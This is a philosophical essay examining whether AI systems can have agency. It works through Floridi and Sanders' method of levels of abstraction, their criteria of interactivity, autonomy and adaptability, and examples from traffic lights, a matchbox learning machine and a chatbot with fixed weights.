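*AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019) is a set of short pieces by scholars from several fields who tried to work on agency together at a 2019 summer institute in Edmonton. They decided that separate pieces would express their views better than a single essay. Jon Bowen, a philosopher, writes about the way people and animals visibly pursue goals. Osonde Osoba, an information scientist, is interested in whom we can hold responsible. Abeba Birhane writes about how much freedom to act people have in society, and argues that more privileged people have more agency.

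Birhane's claim that privileged people have more agency does not conflict with Bowen's claim that infants can recognise agents by their movements, since they are about different things. So perhaps nobody can define agency because people use the word to talk about several things, for different purposes.

If this is right, people who share a purpose should find it easier to agree, and to some extent they do. Among the recent definitions that Mitchell and colleagues list, those from LangChain, Anthropic and a group writing for Hugging Face are nearly the same. In all three, an agent is a system in which a large language model directs what the program does next. These organisations build similar software and need a word for it.

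A shared purpose doesn't always lead to agreement, however. Tyler Burge and the followers of Anscombe both want to know which living things really act, but they disagree about nearly every animal. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why each of the separate concepts is hard to define. The word "bank" is ambiguous too, yet both of its meanings are easy to define.

If "agency" covers several concepts, then asking whether AI has it means asking several questions, which can have different answers. A program that books flights may be an agent in LangChain's sense, because a language model decides its next step, and also in the sense that it works on someone's behalf. But it would be odd to hold the program responsible for a missed connection, and whether it has beliefs about the flight is a separate question. Sebo therefore recommends that we ask about the capacities that matter for the problem at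 hand instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents.

### Gold and weeds

Some categories are natural kinds, meaning that their members share an underlying nature whether or not anyone classifies them together. Gold is an example. People used the word for thousands of years before physicists discovered that every gold atom has 79 protons, which gave them an exact definition. If agency is not a natural kind, there may be no underlying nature for researchers to discover and use to define it.

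Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems fits this explanation well. Osoba goes further in Newman and colleagues' collection, saying that agency, as he conceives it, is closer to "a useful fiction" that helps people assign responsibility cleanly.

Bowen takes the opposite view, that goal-directed behaviour is a real kind with distinctive features. A dropped object stops when it hits the ground, but a person who wants to get further down can fetch a shovel, and then a jackhammer if the shovel doesn't work. Bowen suggests that animals evolved to perceive this flexibility directly because it is useful to know what other animals are trying to do. This would explain why agency is easy to recognise but hard to put into a theory. However, people also see agency where there is none, as Heider and Simmel showed with moving geometric figures.

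If Bowen is right, whether a robot acts is an open question that experiments can help answer. For example, we could block the robot's path and see whether it finds another way to its destination. If agency is not a natural kind, there is less to find out. Once we know how the robot behaves and works, we may have to *decide* whether to call it an agent, and the best decision will depend on what we want the word for.

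Agency can be real even if it is not a natural kind. Weeds are not a natural kind, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow, but weeds exist. So a sceptic cannot argue that AI systems lack agency merely because agency is not a natural kind, since the same argument would imply that cats lack agency too.

### The hidden parameter

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. They think other attempts to define agency have failed because they did not specify this level.

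Floridi and Sanders argue that nobody can define living things, intelligent beings or agents by listing necessary and sufficient properties, even though everyone is familiar with them. Experts can give such exact definitions for complicated chemical compounds and difficult mathematical concepts that are unfamiliar to most people. Optimists keep adjusting the list of properties, while pessimists blame the fuzziness of the concepts or give up and rely on examples. Floridi and Sanders think both have overlooked how mathematicians manage to be exact.

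Floridi and Sanders point out that mathematical definitions contain a parameter that people often leave unstated. For example, a square root of 2 is a number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself. This definition is exact, but whether 2 has a square root still depends on which set of numbers is meant. No fraction gives 2 when multiplied by itself, but two real numbers do, one positive and one negative. Floridi and Sanders argue that every definition has a hidden parameter of this sort, namely a level of abstraction.

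Everyday definitions seem absolute because one level is so widely accepted that nobody notices it. Most people agree that whales are mammals, even though whales look like fish, because they accept the biologist's way of describing animals without thinking about it. The level is easier to notice with tomatoes. Botanists classify them as berries, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that they were vegetables for import duties, partly because people eat them with dinner and not for dessert. The ruling didn't contradict botany, because the judges were describing tomatoes by different variables.

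No single level of description dominates discussions of agency. An engineer may describe a thermostat by its temperature reading and the position of its switch, while a philosopher describes people by their reasons and intentions. If each takes their own level for granted, each will think the other's definition of agency obviously wrong. Floridi and Sanders advise choosing a level before trying to say what an agent is, then stating the conditions for being an agent at that level. They call this an effective characterisation, and offer it in place of a definition valid at every level.

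The older survey contains some evidence for their diagnosis. Franklin and Graesser noticed that Russell and Norvig's definition depends heavily on what one takes the environment to be, and said that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. Similarly, the payroll program that starts itself once a month merely responds to the date if we describe the computer's clock as something outside the program, but starts without any stimulus if we leave the clock out of our description.

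On this explanation, the question of whether a chatbot is an agent is incomplete until it specifies a level of abstraction. Similarly, a passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the station but not relative to her seat, and both are matters of fact. A chatbot could be an agent at one level of abstraction and not at another, with a definite answer at each. The claim that AI has no agency is also incomplete if it doesn't specify a level.

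The diagnosis does not explain every disagreement. Anscombe could describe the thermostat with the same variables as the engineer and still deny that it acts, because she thinks acting requires reasons. Floridi and Sanders can reply that she wants a level of abstraction that includes reasons. But then she and the engineer disagree about which level is right for agency, which may be no easier to settle than their original disagreement.

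The most plausible reason no level has come to dominate definitions of agency is that people use the concept for several purposes, which call for different variables. A hidden level can't be the whole reason agency resists definition, since the definition of a whale has one too.

### Turing's test

Floridi and Sanders find a precedent in Alan Turing's 1950 paper, where he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) compare this to a driving test, where an examiner watches the candidate drive instead of trying to define an acceptable driver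 in terms of eyesight, reaction times, coordination and experience.

Turing's question has a definite answer because he fixed what the interrogator can observe. She can read the players' replies but cannot see or hear the players, and how they produce their replies makes no difference. The words "as often" in his question also mean that someone has to compare her rate of mistakes over many games. With different rules, a machine might get a different result. The Loebner competition, a later contest based on Turing's test, had its own question format and scoring system, and it attracted chatbots that would have had no chance under Turing's rules.

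According to Floridi (2012), Turing was the first to make clear that we can answer a conceptual question only by fixing the level of abstraction at which an answer would make sense. Floridi considers this one of Turing's greatest contributions.

Turing's critics usually object that his test ignores something important, such as creativity, spontaneity, emotional involvement or having a body. Floridi and Sanders interpret them as saying that he chose the wrong level of abstraction, which makes the objection precise enough to discuss. Searle's Chinese Room suggests a more basic objection, that a system might give the right replies without understanding anything. Even if we chose a level that included how the replies are produced, Searle would still ask whether anything at that level amounts to understanding.

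The comparison with a driving test has the same weakness. A bad driver can pass by luck, so passing is only evidence that someone drives well. If success in Turing's game is likewise only evidence of thinking, we still need to know what thinking is. Turing avoided this problem by replacing the question, but a critic can reply that she wanted the original one answered. Anyone who thinks that meeting Floridi and Sanders' conditions is at most a sign of agency can make the same reply to them.

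## How can agency be specified at a stated level of abstraction?

Before defining an agent, Floridi and Sanders set out a general way to state exactly how one is describing something. They call it the method of abstraction, and they adapted it from techniques computer scientists use to specify programs. It has only a few steps, which a traffic light can illustrate.

### Describing a traffic light

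The method begins with typed variables. A variable is a symbol that stands for something unknown or changeable, and its type is the set of values it may take. For a traffic light in Rome, we might write

colour : {red, amber, green}

which means that the variable called colour always has one of these three values. In Oxford, where red and amber light up together for part of the cycle, we would need a fourth value, red-amber. The Oxford variable has the same name as the Roman one, but it is a different typed variable because its type is different.

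So far, colour is only a symbol. It becomes an observable once we state which feature of which system it represents, such as the colour now showing on the north side of a particular crossing. The same typed variable can represent different things. Floridi and Sanders imagine a researcher in Oxford who uses h for people's heights in feet and a colleague in Rome who uses it for heights in metres. If they compared figures without noticing the difference in units, the Romans would appear to be much shorter.

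Floridi and Sanders allow observables that belong only to a theory constructed for analysis. The word "observable" is therefore slightly misleading, since nobody has to be able to see or measure the feature. A philosopher can treat people's intentions as an observable, provided she states what values it may take.

A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For example, the set that contains only colour is a level of abstraction for a traffic light. It leaves out how bright the light is, how high it stands and how long it has been red. A driver can manage without most of this, but an electrician repairing the light probably can't. The two describe the same light at different levels, which belong to their descriptions and are not layers of the light itself. Floridi and Sanders doubt that reality is divided into layers at all.

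The level of abstraction determines which questions we can answer. If it includes only colour, we can say that the light is red but not that it has been red for an unusually long time. Floridi gives the example of a coin in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. If the level includes only the outcome of a single toss, we cannot tell whether the coin is fair, because we can judge fairness only over many tosses. To do that, we need a level that includes the number of tosses and a list of their outcomes.

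### Which combinations can occur

A level specifies the values each observable can have, but some combinations of these values may never occur. Suppose the crossing has four lights, and we describe them with four observables, n, e, s and w, each of type {red, amber, green}. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, including one in which all four lights are green, which never occurs when the lights work properly.

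Floridi and Sanders therefore add a predicate, which is a condition that each combination of values either meets or fails. They call this predicate the behaviour of the system at that level. The predicate "n, e, s and w are not all green" excludes only one of the 81 combinations, which would not make for a very safe crossing. A better one is

(n = red and s = red) or (e = red and w = red)

which means that at any moment at least one of the two roads has red lights at both ends. Nine combinations meet the first half of this condition, nine meet the second, and one (all red) meets both, so 17 remain.

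People can choose a level of abstraction by picking whatever observables suit their purposes, but that choice doesn't determine what is true at that level. If faulty wiring turns all four lights at a crossing green, a predicate that rules out that combination is false of the crossing.

An observable can also be a function of time. In an example from Floridi and Sanders, a wine cellar owner who wants to know how a wine ages needs a function that assigns a quality to each year. For the traffic light, a function could assign a colour to each moment of a day, and the behaviour could then require that amber always follows green. A level can therefore specify how long someone observes the system, as well as which features she observes.

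### Coarser and finer levels

A company that builds traffic lights needs something more precise than "red". Floridi and Sanders give it a second level, whose only observable is the wavelength of the light, wl, which can be any positive real number. A traffic light does not show most of these wavelengths, so the behaviour has to restrict wl to three bands. If λ_red and λ_red′ are the shortest and longest wavelengths that count as red, and similarly for the other colours, the predicate is

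(λ_red ≤ wl ≤ λ_red′) or (λ_amber ≤ wl ≤ λ_amber′) or (λ_green ≤ wl ≤ λ_green′)

A rule connects the two levels by assigning each colour a band of wavelengths, so the colour is red if and only if wl lies in the red band. Every colour has at least one wavelength, and every permitted wavelength belongs to exactly one colour. We can therefore translate any permitted wavelength into a colour, but we cannot recover the exact wavelength from the word "red". Floridi and Sanders call levels related in this way nested. The finer level is lower and the coarser level is higher, or more abstract.

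They also require the two descriptions to be consistent. Let p be the behaviour at the coarser level, p* its translation into the terms of the finer level, and q the behaviour at the finer level. The requirement is that

q ⇒ p*

or in other words, that whatever meets the finer condition also meets the coarser one. If the four lights at the crossing can never all be green, their four wavelengths can never all lie in the green band. The finer description may add restrictions of its own, for example that all the red lights must have the same shade, but it may not permit what the coarser description forbids. A set of levels connected like this is a gradient of abstraction.

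A coarse description can make an orderly system look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a chess game in which we can see each piece's column but not its row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, a bishop looks just like a rook, and captures seem to happen by chance. Seeing only the rows would be equally puzzling, but the two views together describe the whole game. Similarly, someone who records only the colour of a traffic light may be unable to predict when it will change, even if an internal timer determines this to the second.

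### States and transitions

Agents change, so the method also needs a way to describe change. A system's state at a given level consists of the values of its observables at a given moment. Floridi and Sanders treat an agent as a transition system, which is a non-empty set of states and the operations, called transitions, that take the system from one state to another. At the level of colour, the Roman traffic light has three states, with transitions from red to green, green to amber and amber to red.

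A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or yields output to it, and internal otherwise. Suppose the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, and the light changes from green to amber after someone presses it. This change is external at a level that includes button presses as input, but internal at a level that includes only the colour, because nothing in that description prompted it. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives a similar example of a car accelerating to 60 miles an hour. This is an internal transition if we observe the car's speed but ignore the time, the accelerator pedal and the fuel.

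The same transition can be internal at one level of abstraction and external at a lower level, which includes more detail. This is not a contradiction, because calling a transition internal means only that the environment plays no part in it as described at that level.

### Jan and the earthquake

Floridi and Sanders apply this method to a human being called Jan and ask what makes Jan an agent. The roughest answer is that Jan can start a change, produce an effect or exert power on something else. Jan is no different from an earthquake at a level that includes only this, and Floridi and Sanders think that is correct. But they also think earthquakes can hardly count as agents, so they conclude that this level leaves out too much and that we need a lower one, at which Jan and the earthquake differ.

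This step relies on a judgement about earthquakes that does not come from the method. The method lets people state criteria exactly, but it does not determine which criteria to choose. Floridi and Sanders take their three criteria from earlier work on artificial agents, and say only that the right level of abstraction is "probably" one that includes them.

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
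- Autonomy: the system can change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which it changes state.

Let T(s, i) be the set of states that may come next when the system is in state s and receives input i, and let T(s, –) be the corresponding set when it receives no input. The system is interactive if, for some s and i, T(s, i) contains a state other than s. It is autonomous if, for some s, T(s, –) contains a state other than s, so it must have at least two states. It is adaptable if its interactions can replace T with a different rule. Floridi and Sanders say that one might view an adaptable system as learning from experience. A system that meets all three criteria at a given level of abstraction is an agent at that level.

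If we observe only its colour, a traffic light that runs on a hidden timer is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If we also observe the pedestrian button, the light becomes interactive. It remains autonomous because it continues through its cycle when nobody presses the button, but it is still not adaptable because it responds to every press in the same way.

Now suppose that a controller counts the passing cars and, over several weeks, gives the busier road a longer green light. If our level of abstraction includes the lights, the button and the cars, but not the controller's stored counts, then the rule by which the lights change has changed with experience. The traffic light meets all three criteria and is an agent at this level. Some readers will reject the criteria because changing the lights is so unlike making a phone call or knitting a sweater, but the example shows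 that the criteria are clear enough to give a definite answer, even an unwelcome one.

Many people who write about AI use "autonomy" differently from Floridi and Sanders. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts the three criteria and adds a fourth, normativity, after comparing them with an account that requires goals. But it explains autonomy as functioning without direct external control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale of autonomy that runs from carrying out a single automated task to performing every task without oversight. A factory machine that moves only when a part arrives in front of it can work without oversight, but it is not autonomous in Floridi and Sanders' sense. A traffic light is autonomous in their sense, although it performs only one simple task.

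### Rocks, a juggernaut and some matchboxes

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* illustrates the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability with a table of examples, all at a level of abstraction that consists of what a video camera could record in about 30 seconds. A rock meets none of the criteria, and a human being meets all three. A postbox is only interactive, and a pendulum is only autonomous. A closed ecosystem is autonomous and adaptable but not interactive. A juggernaut (a force that crushes whatever is in its way) is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders leave one row blank because they find it difficult to conceive of something that is only adaptable at this level.

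Even the rock's place in the table depends on the level. Floridi and Sanders point out that someone who watches a rock for ten seconds with the naked eye from ten metres away will see no interaction with its surroundings. But over a long period the rock erodes, and it absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night. At a level that includes these changes and the weather that causes them, the rock is interactive. It is still not an agent, because as far as anyone could tell at that level, it changes only in response to its surroundings and always by the same rules.

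Adaptability is the hardest of the three criteria to apply, because one has to distinguish a change in a system's state from a change in its rules. Floridi and Sanders illustrate the difference with Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961 and built from matchboxes and beads. Each of the roughly 300 positions in which Menace may have to move has its own matchbox, filled with coloured beads that represent the possible moves. For each move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the bead it used from each box, so that it becomes less likely to play the same way again. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win, and with enough games Menace stops losing.

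Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent's moves, but she has no way to tell whether its manner of choosing moves will ever change. At this level, Menace is not adaptable. Someone who watches a long series of games will see its results improve, and ordinary statistics will show her that the rule has changed. At this second level, Floridi and Sanders call Menace an agent. (They add that it is no longer adaptable at a level that includes the beads, since its changing choices then follow from its state by a fixed procedure.)

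They also call Menace autonomous at each of these levels, and note that its moves appear nondeterministic. But being unpredictable is different from changing state without a stimulus. Nobody can predict how a die will land, yet it doesn't roll until someone throws it. Most of Menace's moves are replies to an opponent. The best reason to call it autonomous is that it moves first in each game. The difference matters for chatbots because their replies are often partly random.

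### A language model with fixed weights

Floridi and Sanders proposed their criteria long before today's chatbots existed, so the following example is an addition to theirs. Suppose a chatbot is based on a language model whose weights stay fixed while the chatbot is in use. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds to text. Whenever a user sends a message, the program gives the model the whole conversation so far, known as the context, and the model produces a reply. The program has no other memory and does nothing between messages.

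Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France and it replies "Paris". She then tells it to write only in capital letters from now on. When she repeats her question, it replies "PARIS".

The first level has two observables, the latest message and the latest reply. At this level, any rule for the chatbot's responses has to specify which replies may follow which message. The question about France used to lead to "Paris", but now the same question leads to "PARIS". The rule seems to have changed because of something the user said in between, so the chatbot is adaptable at this level.

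Another level of abstraction includes the whole context and the reply. When the user repeats her question, the chatbot's input is different, because the context now contains her request for capital letters. One fixed rule covers both replies, so the chatbot is not adaptable at this level.

We can also write this down exactly. Let P(r | c) be the probability that the model gives reply r to context c. Since the weights are fixed, P is fixed too. Let m be the latest message and h_t the part of the conversation that came before it at turn t. Someone who observes only the latest message and reply will find that the probability of a reply is

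Q_t(r | m) = P(r | h_t, m)

As the conversation gets longer, h_t changes, and Q_t changes with it, even though P stays the same throughout.

A single change from "Paris" to "PARIS" would be weak evidence of a new rule, since the chatbot might have chosen between them at random. As with the coin, the level of abstraction would need to include many replies. If the user asks the question fifty times before her request and fifty times after it, and the capitals appear only afterwards, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

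The two levels differ in what a rule may refer to. At the first level, a rule can refer only to the latest message, while at the second it may refer to anything said earlier. This difference remains even though someone with a complete record of the messages and replies could reconstruct the context. The same is true of Menace. Someone who had recorded every game, and who knew how the operator had first filled the matchboxes, could work out which beads were in them without looking inside.

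Floridi and Sanders complicate this result when they say that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if a system's transition rules are part of its internal state and discernible at the chosen level. The context contains the instruction to use capital letters. One could perhaps treat that instruction as a stored rule and call the chatbot adaptable even when the whole context is in view, provided that it was also autonomous. But this is hard to reconcile with their verdict on Menace at the level that includes the beads. They worked out the Menace case in much more detail, so it seems safer to follow that verdict.

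The length of observation matters here as it did for the rock. Suppose the company behind the chatbot trains it on users' conversations every few months and replaces the old weights. Over a year, P itself changes as a result of the chatbot's interactions. The chatbot is then adaptable even at a level that includes the whole context, as long as we regard the successive versions as one system.

### Adding a timer

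The chatbot has not been autonomous at either level so far, because it does nothing until a message arrives. Suppose a timer now starts the program at eight every morning, and the model reads the context and writes the user a reminder. Whether the system is now autonomous depends on how we describe the timer, as it did for the payroll program that starts itself once a month.

The system is autonomous if we leave the timer out, but not if we include the timer's signal as an input from the environment. If we instead include the timer as part of the system, its advance from 7:59 to 8:00 is one of the system's own changes of state, and the system is again autonomous. So besides listing the observables, we have to state which of them belong to the system and which are inputs from outside.

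Floridi and Sanders give a similar example of a device that changes colour in response to events in its environment. They treat the device as autonomous if we observe only its colour, but as interactive and not autonomous if we include those events as inputs.

Their definition of an internal transition as one without input or output causes trouble here. A reminder is output, so sending it would be an external transition even if nothing had prompted it. But they also define autonomy simply as the ability to change state without a stimulus. We can satisfy both definitions by treating the system's waking up as an internal transition and sending the reminder as a separate, external one.

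The results are as follows.

| What the level includes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message and reply; no timer fitted | yes | no | yes | no |
| Whole context and reply; no timer fitted | yes | no | no | no |
| Latest message and reply; timer left out, or part of the system | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Latest message and reply; timer's signal as an input | yes | no | yes | no |
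| Whole context and reply; timer left out, or part of the system | yes | yes | no | no |
| Whole context and reply; timer's signal as an input | yes | no | no | no |

The chatbot is an agent in only one of the six rows. It is autonomous there because it has a timer, which is a weak form of autonomy that an alarm clock also has.

*Position* (2025), a paper on software agents that people build around language models, is more sceptical. It concedes that these programs appear to satisfy the usual criteria for agency "in abundance", but argues that they struggle to satisfy any of these criteria because of faults in the underlying models. This does not conflict with the third row of the table, because Floridi and Sanders' criteria concern whether a system can change in certain ways at all, not how reliably it does so. A chatbot that forgot about the capital letters after two more messages would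 still have been adaptable. Anyone who thinks that an agent must be more stable than this can add a further criterion, and make it exact by including an observable for how long the chatbot keeps to an instruction.

### What someone can now check

Two people who disagree about whether this chatbot, with its timer, is an agent may just be thinking of different rows of the table. If they are thinking of the same row and still disagree, they can test the chatbot by sending it the same message before and after an instruction, or by leaving it alone for a day to see whether it does anything.

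Such tests can more easily confirm that a system meets a criterion than that it fails one. One unprompted reminder shows that the chatbot is autonomous at the chosen level, but a day without reminders doesn't rule this out, because the timer might be set to go off once a week. Similarly, someone who watches a traffic light for an hour in which nobody presses the button may wrongly conclude that it is not interactive. To be confident that a system fails a criterion, one needs to observe it for a long time or know something about how it works.

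At any one level of abstraction, the three criteria are necessary and sufficient for being an agent. This effective characterisation is therefore as exact as a strict definition, but it applies only once someone has stated the level.

Floridi and Sanders have stated one thing that artificial agency could be, so it is a mistake to argue that AI has no agency because nobody can say exactly what artificial agency would be. Whether their definition is the right one is a separate question.

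## Does this specification leave intelligence out?

Floridi and Sanders intend their specification to leave intelligence out, because they want an account on which something can be an agent without having a mind. Intelligence here means understanding, reasoning and intention, as distinct from success at tasks, so a program that always wins at chess may have none. If one of the three criteria implicitly required understanding, the account would not achieve this aim, because someone who thinks that machines understand nothing could accept all of it and still deny that machines act.

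### Looking for a hidden mind

Floridi and Sanders explain interactivity by saying that an agent and its environment can "act upon each other". They evidently mean only that each can affect the other, since one of their examples is the gravitational force between two bodies. Read this way, interactivity doesn't rely on the notion of acting, which a definition of agency should avoid. It doesn't require intelligence either, since the Earth and the Moon affect each other without understanding anything.

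Floridi and Sanders' criterion for autonomy requires only a change of state without a stimulus, and a pendulum meets it. The word "autonomy" suggests a person who governs her own life, which takes some reflection, but the criterion doesn't require any.

Floridi and Sanders describe their examples in richer terms than their criteria use. They imagine two agents, H and W, who look after a hospital patient. H and W make flexible decisions based on old and new information, and revise their procedures after seeing which treatments succeed. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, and Floridi and Sanders challenge the reader to say which. Words like "decisions", which do not appear in the criteria, make it hard not to picture two intelligent beings. Two much simpler devices at the bedside could meet all three criteria, and readers would be less inclined to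 class them with doctors.

Adaptability is the hard case because many people regard learning from experience as a mark of intelligence, perhaps the main one. We therefore need to know whether changing one's own rules is already a form of intelligence.

Menace, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, suggests that it is not. Allowing for symmetry, the possible opening moves are the centre, a corner and the middle of a side. If the box for the empty board contains two beads for each move, Menace opens in a corner with probability 2/6, or about 33%. If it wins after opening in a corner, the operator replaces the corner bead it used with four. Five of the nine beads are then corner beads, and the probability rises to about 56%. If it loses, the operator removes the bead, which leaves one corner bead out of five, or 20%.

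If an operator misreads the instructions and rewards defeats instead of victories, Menace will open in a corner less often after winning with that opening and more often after losing with it. Over many games it will get worse. But its interactions still change its rule just as much, so it is equally adaptable under the criterion, which requires change but not improvement.

Even when run properly, Menace learns in a limited way. A person who loses because she failed to block a row will watch for the same danger in positions she has never met. Menace changes only the boxes it used in the game just played. If understanding why a move was bad includes being able to apply the lesson elsewhere, Menace has no understanding of the game.

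An even simpler example is a stiff door hinge that loosens with use. After a thousand openings, the same push swings the door further. At a level of abstraction that includes only the push and the swing, people's interactions with the door have changed the rule by which it moves, so the door is adaptable. (It is not an agent, because it does not move until someone pushes it.) A system can therefore meet the criterion for adaptability through a purely mechanical change. Some systems change their rules because they have understood something, but the criterion does not require this.

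Floridi and Sanders' own example of SmartPaint is more puzzling. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure under it vibrates in ways that could cause fractures. They call it an agent at a level of abstraction that includes both the vibrations and the electrical properties, because it adapts its state to the vibrations. That looks like a mistake, since changing state in response to a stimulus is only interactivity. To be adaptable, the paint would have to start responding differently to the same vibrations. However we classify SmartPaint, we don't have to suppose that it understands anything about the structure it covers.

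### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi and Sanders expected critics to say that the three criteria leave out something essential. Their replies defend the claim that artificial agents can be moral agents, by which they mean agents that can cause moral good or evil. The same objections apply to agency in general.

One objection is that artificial agents have no goals. Floridi and Sanders reply that they could easily add goal-directed behaviour to their definition of an agent and machines could meet that condition, so goals cannot be what separates people from machines. They leave the condition out because they also want to study the moral effects of groups and organisations, which they think are easier to understand without reference to goals.

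This reply is incomplete, because agency could require goals even if machines can have them. If it does, a system could meet all three criteria and still not be an agent. But adding goals as a fourth criterion would not make intelligence a requirement, provided that goal-directed *behaviour* is enough. A homing missile keeps adjusting its course to reach its target without understanding anything about targets.

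According to the objection about intentions, a moral agent must also want to act in a certain way and be aware of what it is doing. Floridi and Sanders answer that such states are "a nice but unnecessary condition". They argue that nobody has guaranteed access to another's mental states, so we should rely on what is observable at the stated level. An agent's intentions matter only later, when we ask whether it is responsible.

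The point about access is weak because something can be necessary even when it is difficult to observe. It can be very hard to tell whether someone who said something false was lying or mistaken, but lying still requires an intention to deceive. Besides, the method of abstraction lets a philosopher include intentions in her level of abstraction.

Floridi and Sanders also point out that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would count human beings as moral agents even if she described them as zombies without feelings or intentions. This is a better argument because it rests on a purpose for which intentions don't matter. But earthquakes also have bad results, so the consequentialist would need another reason to exclude them.

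Another of their examples is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without meaning to do either. They call him a moral agent without responsibility. But he did mean to strike the stranger who turned out to be his father, just as someone who unknowingly alerts a burglar by turning on the light means to turn it on. He is therefore not an example of agency without intention.

The last of these objections is that artificial agents are not free. Floridi and Sanders reply that such agents are free in the sense of being nondeterministic, and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. This reply depends on what "chosen" means. If Menace chooses a move whenever its operator draws a bead from a box, then choosing takes no intelligence, but a roulette wheel chooses numbers in much the same way. If choosing means weighing alternatives, the reply makes reasoning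 a requirement again. Floridi and Sanders need only the first meaning for their account of agency, but it probably won't satisfy anyone who raises the objection.

### Floridi on language models

Nineteen years after Floridi and Sanders proposed their criteria, Floridi had a much more impressive example in chatbots than in a collection of matchboxes. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that language models do not think, reason or understand. They process the form of texts statistically, not their meaning, yet they often produce what a person could produce only by understanding. Floridi concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence".

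Floridi distinguishes this agency from mere causation by the capacity to learn. A sea wave makes a difference to the world, he says, but it cannot learn to make a different or better one. ChatGPT did improve, because its makers used reinforcement learning to adjust its replies. The capacity to learn is close to the criterion of adaptability, but Floridi now also mentions better rules and acting *successfully*. Success requires a standard, and people supplied ChatGPT's by judging which replies were good.

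Floridi also calls this "a form of agency never seen before". That seems an exaggeration, since his earlier work describes a machine from 1961 that learned to play noughts and crosses with no intelligence at all. The difference is how much more these systems can do.

Wong includes Floridi's 2023 article among the works that simply assume that artificial systems can act. This is a fair description of the article, which is a short editorial, mostly about what language models can do and where they fail. But in it Floridi refers to his earlier paper with Sanders, where he argues for artificial agency. A sceptic therefore has to answer that argument, which depends on whether the three criteria are the right ones.

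Floridi has restated the view several times since. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a central claim of the book is that "artificial agency" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". In the book, Floridi also argues that machines succeed without intelligence because people adapt the environment to suit them, which he calls enveloping. A dishwasher could not wash up at a sink, but it does very well inside a closed box built around its way of washing. Similarly, AI has done well at chess, where the rules determine every possible move, and he thinks it struggles in less structured settings.

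Enveloping explains dishwashers and chess programs rather well. It explains chatbots less well, because ordinary conversation has no complete set of rules and nobody redesigned English to suit them. Their makers trained them on an enormous amount of digital text that people had produced for other purposes, but if that text counts as an envelope, the word covers almost anything that helps a system succeed.

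Floridi's 2025 paper in *Philosophy and Technology* presents the view as a thesis about the multiple realisability of agency. A property is multiply realisable if very different things can have it in different ways. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both tell the time, though they share almost no parts. If agency is like this, people may act through understanding and reasons, ants through something simpler, and machines in yet another way.

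Anyone who holds such a thesis has to say what the different cases have in common. Clocks all tell the time, and agents might all meet the three criteria, which do not specify what a system is made of. A sceptic will answer that a machine is more like a clock face painted on a wall, which looks like a clock but does not tell the time. So the thesis clarifies Floridi's position, but it cannot show that a machine is a genuine agent without some agreement about what agency is.

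### Does acting for a reason take understanding?

A critic can accept everything Floridi says about how chatbots work and still conclude that they lack agency. On this view, acting means doing something for a reason, which requires understanding the reason at least a little. A system that understands nothing therefore does not act, and Floridi has described success without intelligence or agency.

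Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that AI agents lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency, because AI systems "are not known to have mental states" of the kind philosophers commonly use to explain actions. But this is a reason to doubt that AI agents have those characteristics, not to deny it.

The critic's argument also depends on the claim that all action is done for reasons. Tyler Burge rejects this claim in his 2009 paper *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms*. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way. Burge counts this as action because the whole organism swims. If a current merely carried the paramecium along, it would not be acting. He says paramecia have primitive agency, but he does not think they have beliefs or intentions, or even that they perceive anything in the full sense.

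If Burge is right, agency does not require understanding, and the critic's first step is false. A follower of Anscombe can reply that the paramecium does not act in Anscombe's sense. That sense is legitimate, but it puts a swimming paramecium in the same category as a drifting one, and the two obviously differ. Most people who ask whether AI systems act want to know whether these systems are more like ants or more like fires, and Burge's sense is more useful for answering that question.

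Burge's example of the paramecium gives only limited support for artificial agency. A paramecium is alive, and Burge explains its agency partly by its needs and the natural functions of its behaviour. The example is therefore a reason not to require understanding for agency, but someone could still insist that an agent must be alive.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast the view that agency is rooted in purposeful action with a "non-intentional" view, on which authentic agency can emerge without prior intentional planning. The non-intentional view does not show that there can be agency without understanding, because someone can act without a plan and still understand what she is doing. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a dog, for example, has not planned to swerve, but she understands what is happening. Burge's paramecium is a better example of agency without understanding.

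Plants are harder to classify. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano considers the idea, popularized by the botanist Stefano Mancuso, that plants solve problems. Striano says that whether solving problems is enough for intelligence, or whether intelligence also involves understanding and reasoning, probably depends on how one defines intelligence. If we define it by problem-solving alone, plants have both agency and intelligence, so they are not examples of agency without intelligence.

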